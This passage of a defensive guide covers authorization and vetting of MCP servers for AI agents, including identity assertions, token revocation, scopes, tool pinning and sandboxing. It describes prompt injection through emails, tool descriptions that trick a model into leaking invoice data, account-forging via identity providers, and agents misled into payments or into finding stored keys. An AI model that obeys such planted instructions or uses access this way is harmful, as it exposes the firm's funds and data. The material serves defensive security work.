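  "iat": "(the time of issue)",
  "exp": "(five minutes after issue)"
}
```

The ID-JAG's audience is the authorization server, so the accounting server would reject it if Desk Agent sent it there. Anthropic, whose Claude applications support EMA, tells authorization servers to check the issuer, signature, type, audience, client, user and expiry time, and to accept each ID-JAG only once. Under the draft, however, a client can present an unexpired ID-JAG again to get another access token.

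Model Context Protocol's documentation page for the extension, *Enterprise-Managed Authorization*, recommends matching users to accounts by the `sub` identifier and falling back on the email address for older accounts. But, as Anthropic warns, whoever runs an identity provider can put any address in the email field. An attacker could open an account with the accounting vendor, register a private identity provider there, and sign an ID-JAG for `bookkeeper@firm.example`. If `https://login.example` searched all its customers' accounts for that address, it would give the attacker a token for the bookkeeper. The server has to search only within the customer account that registered the issuer, and accept only addresses that it has verified or that belong to a domain the customer has verified.

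### What the administrator controls

Under EMA, new employees have access to their approved servers when they first log in. In Anthropic's *Centrally manage authorization for MCP connectors*, an IT engineer describes connecting 2,000 employees through Okta without any extra steps for them. In the same announcement, Supabase's security chief says that using Supabase's server through Claude used to require either owner rights or personal access tokens for the whole team. These endorsements come from launch partners and give examples of the benefits but no measurements.

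EMA also creates a central record of access, because the identity provider receives every request for a grant. Its log can show which employee obtained access to which server, through which client, and with which scopes. In an ordinary OAuth login between two applications, the identity provider has no record of the connection. An administrator can also require a connection to go through the identity provider, which stops an employee from linking a personal account to a work tool by mistake.

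The control is fairly coarse. The identity provider could give the finance group `invoices:read` and `payments:create`, and the sales group only `invoices:read`. The authorization server can narrow this further, and Atlassian, which offers EMA in a private beta, stresses that this server still decides what token to issue. But neither the identity provider nor the authorization server inspects individual tool calls. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* points out that the extension determines whether a user can connect a client to a server and at what scope, but doesn't examine the traffic after that.

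The draft allows finer limits through an optional field, `authorization_details`, which could restrict payments to €5,000 and to approved suppliers. The accounting server would have to interpret and enforce these limits. They would also apply to everything the agent does with the token, because the identity provider sets them before the agent has read the invoice.

Support is still limited. Okta was the only supported identity provider at launch. Tabata and Obuchi (2026) describe their work on an open-source alternative in *Implementing enterprise-managed MCP authorization in Keycloak*, but the Keycloak project classes the feature as experimental and advises against using it in production. At least in Claude, a firm also can't combine EMA with Dynamic Client Registration, because the identity provider writes a fixed client ID into each ID-JAG, and an ID created during dynamic registration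 never matches it.

### Losing the consent screen

With EMA, the bookkeeper doesn't see a consent page saying that Desk Agent wants to create payments. The Agentic AI Foundation argues that companies shouldn't ask each employee to consent to sharing company data, because the administrator should decide who can access it. Tabata and Obuchi add that constant requests cause consent fatigue, in which people approve whatever appears. They give no figures, but the "Allow All" permissions in the Vercel case and the "Always Allow" setting in Claude Desktop suggest that the problem is real.

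The consent screen did have some value, though, because in the mix-up attack it was the bookkeeper's only chance to notice that an exchange-rate service was about to receive payment rights. EMA largely replaces it with a better safeguard, since the identity provider issues no grant for a server the administrator hasn't approved.

EMA's greater drawback is that it gives access to people who never wanted it. Suppose the finance group has 40 members and only six pay invoices. With consent screens, perhaps ten would have connected an agent to the accounting server. With EMA, all 40 agents can obtain payment rights from the first login, including those of people who use Desk Agent only to summarise mail and don't know it can pay anyone. Injected instructions in an email to any of them could then reach the supplier account. An administrator's mistake also affects the whole group, whereas a careless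 employee exposes only one account.

EMA is therefore an improvement where someone sets the scopes for each group. In this example, the administrator could give `invoices:read` to the finance group and `payments:create` to a separate group of six. If the firm instead approves every server with all its scopes for all staff, everyone automatically gets the same access they would have granted by clicking "Allow All".

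The identity provider can also require a new login before it issues a grant for a sensitive server. The login confirms that the bookkeeper is present and alerts them that something is happening, but it doesn't approve a particular payment.

### How quickly revocation takes effect

When an employee leaves, the firm can disable one account at the identity provider instead of removing access on each server. This blocks new grants immediately, but access tokens that clients already hold stay valid until they expire, according to Anthropic's guide for server developers. The Model Context Protocol documentation's claim that revoking access this way takes effect immediately across all MCP clients is therefore true only of new grants.

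Suppose access tokens last one hour and Desk Agent receives one at 9:50. The firm disables the bookkeeper's account at 10:00. The identity provider then refuses new grants, but Desk Agent doesn't need one yet. The accounting server checks the token's signature, audience and expiry time, none of which has changed, so `create_payment` still works. Desk Agent keeps its access for 50 minutes after the bookkeeper's account is disabled, until the token expires at 10:50 and the identity provider refuses its request for a new grant.

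The delay can exceed an hour, because the ID-JAG has a lifetime too. If Desk Agent receives a five-minute ID-JAG just before 10:00 and presents it just before 10:05, the new access token works until almost 11:05. Ignoring small differences between clocks, the limit is:

longest delay = lifetime of the ID-JAG + lifetime of the access token

| ID-JAG | Access token | Longest delay |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 10 minutes |
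| 5 minutes | 1 hour | 1 hour 5 minutes |
| 5 minutes | 24 hours | 24 hours 5 minutes |

The last row uses the sample values in the draft by Parecki and colleagues. They are not recommendations, but if a developer copies them, a dismissed employee's agent keeps its access to the accounts for another day.

Several faults can extend access beyond this limit:

- **Refresh tokens.** The draft advises authorization servers not to issue refresh tokens in exchange for an ID-JAG. If `https://login.example` does so anyway, Desk Agent can renew its access without going back to the identity provider.
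- **Older connections.** An employee who connected through the ordinary login before the firm adopted EMA may still have a refresh token from that time.
- **Stale ID tokens.** Desk Agent may hold an ID token that is valid for another hour. The identity provider has to check whether the account is still active, and not only whether the ID token has expired.
- **A different issuer.** Claude can issue the identity assertion itself, a feature in beta. It stops when someone removes the employee from the company's Claude organisation, so disabling the account at the identity provider is enough only if that also triggers the removal.

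Shortening the access token's lifetime is the simplest remedy. Anthropic argues that this doesn't inconvenience users, since the client renews its access in the background. With five-minute tokens, an agent that works for eight hours renews 96 times per server instead of eight times. The agent also depends more on the identity provider, and an outage there would stop it within minutes.

A firm that can't wait even five minutes can have the accounting server check with the authorization server on every call that the token is still active, which adds a request each time. Alternatively, the identity provider can send a notice when it disables an account, using the OpenID Foundation's Shared Signals Framework standard. The notice helps only if the vendor's software responds by cancelling the tokens. There is little public evidence of what companies do. A Model Context Protocol interest group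 began collecting token lifetimes and compatibility problems from real deployments in June 2026.

All of this concerns people who leave. Short lifetimes do very little against a misled agent, since the deletion at PocketOS took nine seconds.

### Scheduled agents and client credentials

Suppose the firm also runs an agent at 2 a.m. every night to compare invoices with bank statements and list any differences. Nobody is available to log in at that hour. The firm could let the agent use the bookkeeper's stored refresh token, but then the log would attribute the agent's actions to the bookkeeper, and the job would stop when the bookkeeper left the firm.

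OAuth has a separate flow for this, called client credentials, in which the program logs in as itself. MCP's first authorization rules mentioned it, later revisions dropped it, and Model Context Protocol restored it because the specification had nothing to offer when no user was available. It is now an optional extension, which Model Context Protocol recommends for background services and automated build systems. An administrator registers the nightly agent as `reconcile-agent` and decides its scopes, here only `invoices:read`. The agent then requests a token:

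```http
POST /token HTTP/1.1
Host: login.example
Content-Type: application/x-www-form-urlencoded

grant_type=client_credentials
&scope=invoices:read
&resource=https://accounting.example/mcp
&client_assertion_type=urn:ietf:params:oauth:client-assertion-type:jwt-bearer
&client_assertion=(a statement signed by the agent)
```

The signed statement, or client assertion, replaces a password. It contains:

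```json
{
  "iss": "reconcile-agent",
  "sub": "reconcile-agent",
  "aud": "https://login.example",
  "exp": "(one minute after signing)",
  "jti": "(a unique identifier)"
}
```

The authorization server checks the signature with the agent's public key. The extension also permits a client secret, which the agent sends with each token request. Anyone who copies the secret can log in as the agent until the firm changes it. Model Context Protocol recommends signed client assertions instead because they are short-lived and the signing key never leaves the client. It advises firms that use secrets to store them in a secrets manager, replace them regularly and give them minimal permissions.

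Signing still requires the private key to be stored somewhere. If the key is in a file on the agent's machine, an agent that can read files can find it, just as the PocketOS agent found a token.

### Workload identity

Workload identity removes the need for a stored key. A workload is a running program, and it authenticates to an identity provider with credentials from the platform it runs on. *Workload Identity* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026) describes an industry shift towards this arrangement, in which programs don't have to manage secrets themselves.

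SPIFFE is a widely used open standard for such identities. The nightly agent might have the SPIFFE ID `spiffe://firm.example/agents/reconcile`. When the agent starts, software on the same machine (often SPIRE, which implements the standard) examines its process, for example by checking which user account it runs under and which program file it runs from. If these match the administrator's entry, the software gives the agent a short-lived signed document containing that ID, such as a certificate. Anyone who has the public keys for `firm.example` can verify the document.

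The agent can then present this document to `https://login.example` in place of a client secret. IETF's *OAuth SPIFFE Client Authentication* (2026) sets out the rules for this but is still a draft, so a firm should check what its authorization server accepts. MCP's official Python software already has a client-side option for signed assertions from a workload platform, according to Model Context Protocol's *client_credentials*.

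A thief who copies the document can use it only briefly, and there is no permanent key to steal. But SPIFFE identifies a process, not the task the model is working on. If one process runs agents for 50 employees, the agents share one SPIFFE ID, and that ID alone can't keep one employee's agent out of another's data. SPIFFE also doesn't stop a misled agent, and neither does a sender-constrained token, so the nightly agent still needs its narrow scope.

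### An agent's own identity or a person's

An agent that uses a person's identity has all of that person's permissions, and the log doesn't show which of them acted, as with impersonation in token exchange.

Giving the agent only its own identity creates the opposite problem. Suppose a shared finance agent can read payroll because the payroll manager needs it to. If the accounting server checks only the agent's rights, a bookkeeper without payroll access can get everyone's salary by asking the agent, which makes the agent a confused deputy even though no outside attacker is involved.

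When an agent works for someone, the server therefore needs both identities, and should allow only what both may do. Ping Identity demonstrates one way to pass both along, by obtaining a new token at each service boundary and using the agent's SPIFFE document as the actor token alongside the user's token. EMA can't yet do this in a standard way. An ID-JAG request may include an actor token, but Parecki and colleagues leave its handling to future extensions. They caution that a client might combine a genuine user's token with an unrelated agent's to overstate what the agent may do. They also point out that the client's identity can't replace the agent's. If Desk Agent runs one agent for mail and another for payments, both may appear as Desk Agent.

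The nightly agent has no user, so it makes sense to give it its own identity. It then keeps working after the person who set it up leaves, and could run for years with nobody responsible for it. The firm should record a named owner for each such agent and assign a new one when the owner leaves.

Standards bodies are moving towards separate identities for agents, though none has finished the rules. At the IETF, the Internet-Draft *AI-Auth* (2026) proposes using existing standards such as SPIFFE and OAuth instead of new ones. An agent acting for a user would authenticate as itself, and the user's identity would remain part of each authorization decision and of the audit record. The draft is a working document and doesn't commit the IETF. The OpenID Foundation's October 2025 white paper, *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, similarly favoured explicit delegation over letting agents impersonate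 users.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has been more tentative. Its February 2026 concept paper on agent identity proposed a demonstration project and asked for comments, including on whether an agent's identity should be fixed or change with the task. A settled answer may take some time, but a firm can already register its scheduled agents separately and keep the user's name in the token whenever there is a user.

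### Test: disable an employee's account

The tester creates a test employee in the finance group, signs in to Desk Agent as that employee, and has the agent call `read_invoice` once a minute. Just after the agent renews its access token, the tester disables the account at the identity provider and notes the time. Disabling the account two minutes before the token expired, for example, would make the delay look far too short.

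The calls must stop within the combined lifetime of the ID-JAG and the access token, which is about 65 minutes with the one-hour token above. The identity provider's log should also record a refusal of the next grant request. If the calls continue past the limit, the tester should look for a refresh token or an older connection. If they stop on time but the firm would not accept that delay after dismissing someone with payment rights, it should ask the vendor for shorter token lifetimes.

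The tester repeats the test with an employee who connected before the firm adopted EMA, since that account is the most likely to have a forgotten refresh token. Finally, the tester disables the account of the person who owns the nightly agent. The job should still run that night, and someone should receive a notice that the agent needs a new owner.

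## Checking an MCP server before relying on it

When an administrator approves the accounting server for the finance group, 40 agents gain access to a program that the firm didn't write. Its developers may have built the login badly, so that a stranger can get in as the bookkeeper. Even if the login works perfectly, the server's tool descriptions or the text it returns may mislead the agent. Researchers have measured login problems fairly well but know much less about misleading servers, which no login check can detect.

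### How many servers require a login

In their May 2026 survey, Zhou and colleagues collected 28,715 candidate addresses from the two search engines and sent each one an MCP handshake, the message that opens a connection. They kept the 7,973 that gave a valid reply. Of these, 40.55 per cent had no authentication, 29.00 per cent used fixed tokens or API keys, and 30.45 per cent used OAuth. The researchers checked 100 of the servers by hand, and all but one were real MCP servers.

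A second assessment, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), audited 414 servers in July 2026 and found that 380 (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth. That count includes servers that use keys or fixed tokens, so the comparable figure from the May survey is 69.55 per cent, not 40.55 per cent.

Most of the remaining gap probably comes from how Padilla selected servers. The scanner confirmed a server only if it completed the handshake without credentials, and servers that returned an authentication error were not audited. A properly configured OAuth server refuses any request without a token, so this excluded most of the servers that would have lowered the figure. Padilla sometimes describes the 91.8 per cent as unauthenticated, which overstates the problem. Only one scan recorded whether servers offered their tools without any credential, and 106 of its 464 confirmed servers (23 per cent) did.

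*Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) has the newest and by far the largest count. It gathered 332,130 server addresses from package registries, certificate logs, MCP directories and configuration files on GitHub. On 12 November 2026, 101,363 of them completed a handshake without credentials, and 159,724 required credentials. The rest presumably gave no usable reply. Among the servers that replied, 38.8 per cent were open, which is close to the May figure. The count doesn't separate servers that use OAuth from those that use API keys.

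| | Zhou and colleagues | Padilla | Pouryousef and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of addresses | Two security search engines | Eleven sources, including registries, directories and search engines | Registries, certificate logs, directories, configuration files |
| Servers counted | 7,973 | 414 | 261,087 |
| Counts servers that refuse strangers | Yes | Mostly not | Yes |
| Without OAuth | 69.55% | 91.8% | Not measured |
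| Without any authentication | 40.55% | 23% in one scan | 38.8% |

A server may be open on purpose. Pouryousef and colleagues called read-only tools on open servers, and 79,892 of the servers returned usable results. Many of these may offer public information, such as exchange rates, that needs no login. A server with the firm's invoices should require one, and the firm can check whether it does in a minute by sending a `tools/call` request for `read_invoice` without a token.

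### From 2,428 OAuth servers to 119

A server can use OAuth incorrectly, so Zhou and colleagues tested the login itself. They could test only a small fraction of the 2,428 OAuth servers this way.

| Reason for exclusion | Servers excluded | Servers left |
|---|---|---|
| (All OAuth servers) | | 2,428 |
| No advertised way for a new client to register itself | 1,310 | 1,118 |
| Duplicate of another server | 387 | 731 |
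| No login required after all | 32 | 699 |
| Registration missing, connection failed, or company access controls | 573 | 126 |
| Login finished without any action by the user | 7 | 119 |

All 119 servers had at least one flaw, but they were not a random sample, so the result doesn't show that every OAuth server has one. The researchers needed servers that let strangers register a client automatically, and open registration causes the most common flaw they found. They also had to exclude 316 servers with strict company access controls, whose operators may well be more careful than average. The search engines can also miss servers behind firewalls and content delivery networks.

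### Nine ways a login can fail

The researchers sorted the flaws into four categories with nine types. Some servers had several.

| Category | Flaw | Servers, of 119 |
|---|---|---|
| Client registration | Accepts any redirect address from an anonymous client | 114 |
| | Accepts a client ID that nobody registered | 12 |
| Access to an outside service | Requires PKCE from the client but omits it on the second hop | 12 |
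| | Accepts a changed redirect address hidden in the `state` value | 7 |
| Clients on users' own computers | Makes PKCE optional or accepts a weak form of it | 81 |
| | Doesn't show the user the redirect address | 72 |
| Ordinary OAuth mistakes | Doesn't check the redirect address properly | 28 |
| | Accepts the same authorization code twice | 6 |
| | Uses a missing or predictable `state` value | 3 |

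The survey reports 325 flaws, although its counts for the nine types add up to 335. The difference doesn't affect the main pattern. The researchers checked each flaw by hand and discarded 54 false alarms from their software. They stopped before taking over any real user's account, so the survey counts openings for attack, not actual thefts.

The most common flaw lets an attacker register a client called "Desk Agent" with their own redirect address and send the bookkeeper a login link for it. If the bookkeeper approves, the code goes to the attacker. Seven of the nine public vulnerability numbers the researchers obtained are for this flaw.

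Calling it a flaw in 114 servers is somewhat harsh. Open registration is meant to accept clients that the server has never seen, and a host running in the cloud needs a redirect address on its own domain. The approval page should then protect the user by showing where the code will go, but 72 servers didn't show this. Since only 119 servers were tested, at least 67 of them (114 + 72 − 119) must have had both flaws. On those servers, the approval page would not have shown the bookkeeper that the code was going to a stranger.

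The redirect check matters just as much for clients that are already registered. Of the 28 servers that failed it, 15 accepted a completely different domain, so an attacker could change the redirect address in a genuine login link.

One such server, which managed documents and projects, also accepted logins without PKCE. Zhou and colleagues attribute the account takeover to the combination of this and the faulty redirect check. However, an attacker who writes the link can include their own code challenge and keep the matching verifier. Requiring PKCE would therefore not have been enough if the client had no secret, and the developer had to fix the redirect check.

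PKCE was optional or weak on 81 servers. The weak form, called `plain`, sends the verifier instead of a hash of it, so anyone who can read the login address in a browser history also has the verifier. Desk Agent always uses the hashed form, but an attacker can still start a login without it on a server that permits this.

### Misleading tool descriptions

Suppose the exchange-rate server passes every login test. It offers one tool, `get_rate`, which, according to its description, needs the complete invoice to choose the right rate. A model that follows this description will send the supplier's name and account number to the server. The bookkeeper sees the correct rate in the reply and has no reason to suspect anything.

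The host gives the model the descriptions from all connected servers together, so text from the exchange-rate server can also influence how the agent uses another server's `create_payment` tool. Two servers might also both offer a tool named `read_invoice`. Metere (2026) warns in *Attested Tool-Server Admission* that a host may then send calls meant for the accounting server to the other one.

Estimates of how many servers hide instructions in their tool descriptions vary a lot. In *Same Name, Different Server*, Kraishan (2026) scanned the code of 14,353 servers from the official MCP registry for such instructions, including orders to conceal an action from the user. The scan found none, and Kraishan calculates an upper limit of 0.027 per cent. But the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 code repositories, and a limit based on those alone would be about 0.09 per cent. The scan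 could also miss disguised instructions.

Padilla's software, by contrast, flagged 47 of 414 servers for tool poisoning. That category also includes tool lists that change during a connection, and nobody has measured how often the software is wrong. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study that found tool poisoning in 5.5 per cent of 1,899 servers. Of the three results, Kraishan's is the most informative about open attacks on public servers, which seem to be rare. It doesn't cover servers that an attacker sets up to target one firm.

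These counts don't measure how often a model would be misled. The leaks that Dong and colleagues recorded give some idea, since the models often put customer data into a tool's empty fields despite a rule against it.

### Text that steers the agent

A server with accurate tool descriptions can still return text that changes what the agent does next. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) notes that the server needn't be malicious, because a harmless one may pass on outside content without making it safe. The mail server does this whenever it returns a supplier's message.

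Some operators also profit from influencing the agent's choices. Pouryousef and colleagues found 226 servers that put advertisements in their tool results. For example, wem3.ai sends shopping links through its own website so that its operator earns a commission. Only 9.3 per cent of the advertisements were explicitly labelled as sponsored, and 64.9 per cent of the links hid their destination.

This is a small share of the servers tested, and an advertisement isn't an attack, but it shows that the operator of a correctly identified server may have different interests from the user. If the bookkeeper asks the agent to find a cheaper office supplier, the agent may mistake a paid recommendation for a neutral search result.

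### Changes after approval

A server that was safe when the firm approved it can become dangerous later. In February 2026, an altered release of Cline's command-line program reached users under the name of a product they already trusted. Cline's program isn't an MCP server, but an intruder could alter a server's package in the same way.

In Kraishan's census, 51.1 per cent of the 8,900 servers with more than one published version had changed their registry description, packages or address. For 370 servers, the address moved to a different host while the name stayed the same. Kraishan doesn't claim that any of these moves were malicious, and most were surely routine, but neither the registry nor an installed client can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

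The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so neither its history nor a version number can reveal whether the description of `get_rate` has changed. *ProbeID* (2026) describes repeated calls to tools on 16 servers over 77 days, during which seven tools began to give different results although every recorded server version stayed the same. One of the seven reports current conditions, which naturally change, so different results don't necessarily indicate tampering.

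### Reviewing and pinning tool definitions

The simplest defence is to read each tool's full definition before approving it, including the descriptions of its arguments. For the exchange-rate server, a reviewer would ask why `get_rate` needs more than two currencies and a date. The reviewer should also read the source code where it is available. *No-Box Vulnerability Analysis* found that 3,007 of 18,770 servers in the official registry offered neither a package nor a link to source code. Even when a remote server's code is published, it may differ from the code the server runs.

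A server's popularity is a poor substitute for reviewing it. Kraishan found almost no correlation between a server's GitHub stars and the number of security problems the scanner flagged. However, only 56 per cent of the flags in a hand-checked sample were correct, and the scanner's errors may hide a weak relationship.

A review applies only to the definition that the reviewer read. Pinning extends it by recording that definition and comparing it with what the server sends later:

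1. When the firm approves `get_rate`, the host stores a hash of the tool's name, description and argument schema.
2. Whenever the client fetches the tool list again, the host computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the host blocks the tool and shows the reviewer the old and new definitions.
4. The tool becomes available again only after the reviewer approves the new definition.

*MCP-38* (2026) recommends storing such hashes because MCP has no built-in way to verify that a tool is unchanged. The paper predates the July revision, but the hosts tested since then still lacked this check. *SchemaCaps* (2026) tested what MCP software did when an approved tool began to accept more arguments or values. None of the six configurations whose behaviour the researchers could determine asked for approval again. MCP's official TypeScript software sent the wider call without comparing the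 tool's old and new definitions. Vercel's AI software can report a change, but only if a developer turns this on.

*When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) found that 32 of 41 open-source hosts had no approval step for ordinary MCP tool calls by default. Of those 32, 16 were finished applications. The other 16 were toolkits, which let developers add an approval step to the agents they build.

Pinning also creates work. In the updates that *SchemaCaps* analysed, pinning whole definitions would have required 2,004 new approvals for existing tools, including 807 for changes only to a description or title. A firm could avoid those 807 approvals by pinning only the argument schema, but it would then miss a newly misleading description. That is a poor choice for an agent, because the model decides how to use a tool partly from its description. Pinning everything is manageable for a firm with few servers,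 but at a firm with hundreds of tools, reviewers may end up approving every change without reading it.

Pinning doesn't help if the definition was misleading from the start and the reviewer missed it. It also can't detect a change in the code behind an unchanged definition. *MCP-38* gives the example of a server that loads part of its program from an outside network, where an attacker replaces the files. Pinning doesn't check the text in tool results either.

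*ProbeID* tests a way to detect changes in a tool's behaviour. The host calls the tool with known inputs and compares the answers with earlier ones. When the researchers altered tools in 16 benchmark tasks, this check reduced the share of corrupted calls from 6.3 to 1.7 per cent. It suits a tool like `get_rate`, because the firm can ask for the rate on a past date, but each check of `create_payment` would make a payment unless the bank has a test system. A malicious server could also answer the test calls correctly and give wrong answers to the rest.

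### Confining local servers

If the exchange-rate server runs on the bookkeeper's computer, it can do harm without misleading the model. It has the bookkeeper's privileges, so a malicious update could read saved passwords or the API key for the accounts as soon as the host starts it.

A malicious server can also get onto the computer through a link or an imported settings file that adds it to the host's configuration. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends that hosts ask for explicit approval before any such change. The host should show the exact command it is about to run, because a server's display name doesn't show what the command does.

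A local server that isn't malicious may still contain a flaw that gives others access to files. *My Credentials, Please* (2026) reports an automated scan that flagged possible flaws of this kind in 2,818 of 4,292 local open-source servers. Nobody has confirmed these flaws, and Kraishan's work suggests caution because only 7 of the 42 command injection flags Kraishan checked by hand were real.

Some servers can also be reached from places their users don't expect. Kraishan estimates that about 6.8 per cent of the scanned servers listen on every network connection, switch off authentication, or let any website send them requests. A web page open in the bookkeeper's browser might then be able to call a tool on the same computer.

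A sandbox limits the damage from all of these. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* recommends running a server without administrator rights, with access only to its own working folder and the network addresses its tools need. The exchange-rate server doesn't need the bookkeeper's files, and the only outside address it needs is its rate provider's. In this sandbox, a malicious update could still return a false rate, but it could not read the key to the accounts or send it to an attacker.

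The sandbox protects less when the server needs powerful access. A local accounting server needs a bank credential and a connection to the bank, so an altered version could make payments from inside the sandbox. The sandbox also doesn't filter the descriptions and results that the server sends to the model. The firm can't sandbox a remote server, because it runs on someone else's computer.

### Attested admission

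For remote servers, Metere proposes a stricter check before the host makes any call. In attested admission, the host accepts a server only if a party that the firm trusts has signed a statement about it. The host then permits only the tools that the firm has approved. The accounting server would publish a statement like this at a standard address on its domain:

```json
{
  "v": 1,
  "id": "example.accounting",
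  "publisher": "accounting-vendor",
  "version": "2.3.1",
  "clearance": "confidential",
  "capabilities": ["mcp-server"],
  "netAllowedHosts": ["accounting.example"],
  "signerKeyId": "trusted-signer-2026",
  "signature": "(a signature over the other fields)"
}
```

The `clearance` value is the most sensitive level of data the server may handle. Levels have numerical ranks, for example 0 for public, 1 for internal and 2 for confidential. The host accepts the server only if

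rank of the server's clearance ≥ rank of the data's level

Before making this comparison, the host checks that the signing key is on the firm's list of trusted keys, has not expired, and is authorized to sign for this level. It also verifies the signature, which any change to the statement would invalidate, so a server can't raise its own clearance. The host then checks that the server's address is in `netAllowedHosts`, which stops an impostor on another domain from using a copy of a valid statement. The firm fixes its list of trusted keys when the host starts, so nobody can add a key while the host is running.

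Each accepted server has its own list of permitted tools. Suppose the firm lists `read_invoice` and `create_payment`, and the vendor later adds a tool that creates users. The host refuses calls to the new tool, even if the server advertises it and a misled model requests it. The host records its decisions in a log where each entry depends on the one before, so an auditor can detect a deleted entry.

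Metere tested these rules with names and statements that a language model had invented to get past them. The host refused all 27,025 distinct tool names and all 14,378 forged statements. As in Hagverdiyev's experiment, these results follow almost entirely from the design, because the host accepts only exact names from its list and the model had no trusted key to sign with. The adversarial tests were more useful earlier, when they exposed a weakness in how the host tied a statement to a server's address, which led to the address check. Metere works for the company that makes the software, and no outside group appears to have repeated the tests.

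The larger obstacle is that public servers don't yet publish such statements. Metere's example uses Google's Gmail server, which has none, so the host relies on a locally signed record of the server's address and permitted tools. Until more operators adopt the method, a firm benefits from the tool list but has to verify the server's identity another way.

Even full attested admission doesn't cover changes to tool descriptions, because the signed statement doesn't contain them. If the description of `read_invoice` changes, the host still permits the tool because its name is still on the list, so the firm also needs to pin descriptions. Metere also treats harmful text in results and misuse of permitted tools as out of scope. To catch a payment of €9,800 to the wrong account, the firm needs rules on the arguments of each call.

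| Defence | Problem it can stop | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Review | A misleading definition at the time of approval | Later changes |
| Pinning | A changed definition | Changed behaviour behind the same definition |
| Sandbox | A local server's access to other files and addresses | Misuse of access the server needs |
| Attested admission | An unapproved server or tool | Changed descriptions and harmful results |

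### Test: change a tool's description after approval

The tester needs a test server that the firm controls, with one harmless tool such as `get_rate`. The tester connects Desk Agent to the server, approves the tool and has the agent call it once. If the host offers an "Always Allow" setting, the tester turns it on, because a changed tool is most dangerous when calls no longer need approval.

The tester then adds a harmless sentence to the description, for example that rates come from the previous working day, and changes nothing else. After reconnecting Desk Agent, the tester asks for another rate. To pass, the host must block the call or require approval again. It should also show the new description next to the old one.

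The server's log should show that the client fetched the tool list after the change. Otherwise, the host may still be using the old description, and the test would not show how the host reacts to a new one.

The tester repeats the test with the original description and one new optional argument, because some software compares only part of the definition. *SchemaCaps* found, for example, that version 0.4.2 of the security scanner mcp-scan compared descriptions but not argument schemas, so it would miss the new argument.

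If the host fails either test, the firm can put a gateway between the host and its servers to pin full tool definitions and block any tool whose definition changes. Without a gateway, the firm should connect the host only to servers whose operators it trusts to announce changes.

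## Choosing scopes and asking for more during a task

After a firm has checked the accounting server, it still has to decide how much of that server the agent may use. In the login described earlier, Desk Agent requested `invoices:read` and `payments:create` together, before it had read any invoices. It could instead start with `invoices:read` and request `payments:create` once there is an invoice to pay. How much this helps depends on how the server's developer divides the tools into scopes and how carefully people read what they approve.

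### From a list of tools to a set of scopes

A developer can derive the scopes by asking three questions about each tool: whether it changes anything, whether someone can undo the change, and whether it affects anyone outside the firm. Tools can share a scope if the answers match and they work on the same kind of data. The bookkeeper's six tools then need five scopes:

| Tool | What it does | Can the firm undo it? | Scope |
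|---|---|---|---|
| `search_mail` | Reads | Nothing to undo | `mail:read` |
| `read_mail` | Reads | Nothing to undo | `mail:read` |
| `send_mail` | Sends text to anyone | No | `mail:send` |
| `read_invoice` | Reads | Nothing to undo | `invoices:read` |
| `update_invoice` | Changes a record | Yes, if the server keeps old versions | `invoices:write` |
| `create_payment` | Moves money | Rarely | `payments:create` |

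Having only one read scope and one write scope per server would be simpler, but an agent that only needs to correct a due date would also have permission to empty the account.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, measured how poorly such broad scopes describe what tools do. Three people labelled 120 tools from MCP servers by their effects, such as deleting, sending or spending. Yan then sorted the tools into read, write and admin scopes and inferred the effects from the scope alone. The inferred effects matched the full set of labels for only 16.7 per cent of the tools, while a search for words such as "delete" matched it for 43.3 per cent. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so the scope figure would probably be higher for an average server, but high-stakes tools are also where a wrong scope does the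 most harm.

The server has to enforce the division. Soormally's *MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization* describes a server whose configuration lists the scopes each tool requires. The meaning of a scope should also stay fixed. If the accounting vendor adds an `add_supplier` tool under `invoices:write`, every existing token with that scope can create suppliers. Model Context Protocol lists such silent changes as a common mistake. A separate `suppliers:write` scope would avoid it.

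### Scopes granted and scopes used

To pay invoice 2291, the agent calls `search_mail`, `read_mail`, `read_invoice` and `create_payment`. It doesn't need to send mail or change a record.

| Design | Scopes granted | Scopes used | Tools permitted | Tools used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scope for each server | 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Five scopes, all granted at login | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4 |
| Five scopes, starting with the two for reading | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

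In the first design, the agent uses both of its scopes but also has permission for two tools it doesn't need. Counting only scopes would miss this excess permission.

Under the third design, planted text can't make the agent mail salaries to an outsider or overwrite a supplier's bank details. But it can still make the agent pay €80,000 to any account, as with any tool-level grant.

A firm can make the same count for real work by comparing the scopes in its tokens with the calls in the server's log. The MCP guidance also advises servers to log each request for more scopes and which ones the authorization server granted. If no agent has used a scope for months, the firm can probably remove it.

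### Step-up authorization

Since November 2025, Model Context Protocol has let clients collect scopes gradually through step-up authorization. Suppose Desk Agent's token has only `invoices:read` and the model calls `create_payment`. The accounting server refuses the call:

```http
HTTP/1.1 403 Forbidden
WWW-Authenticate: Bearer error="insufficient_scope",
  scope="payments:create",
  resource_metadata="https://accounting.example/.well-known/oauth-protected-resource/mcp",
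  error_description="Creating a payment requires payments:create"
```

Desk Agent then takes four steps:

1. It reads the missing scope, `payments:create`, from the reply.
2. It adds that scope to the ones it requested before, which gives `invoices:read payments:create`.
3. It opens the browser for a new login with the combined scopes, and the bookkeeper approves.
4. It exchanges the authorization code for a new token and sends the `create_payment` call again.

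If the server refuses again, Model Context Protocol allows only "a few" retries before the client must treat the refusal as permanent. It also recommends that clients track their attempts for each operation. The limit is partly a security measure, because without it a misled model could keep repeating a refused call, opening a new approval page each time, until the bookkeeper gives in. One retry should usually be enough, because servers are supposed to list all the scopes an operation needs in a single reply.

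The nightly agent has no user to approve anything. MCP lets an agent that logs in as itself abandon the call immediately, which is sensible here as long as someone is notified.

Step-up can also fail if the server hides tools. If the accounting server leaves `create_payment` out of the tool list for anyone without `payments:create`, as MCP permits, the model never makes the call that would trigger the 403. A server that relies on step-up therefore has to list tools that the current token can't yet use.

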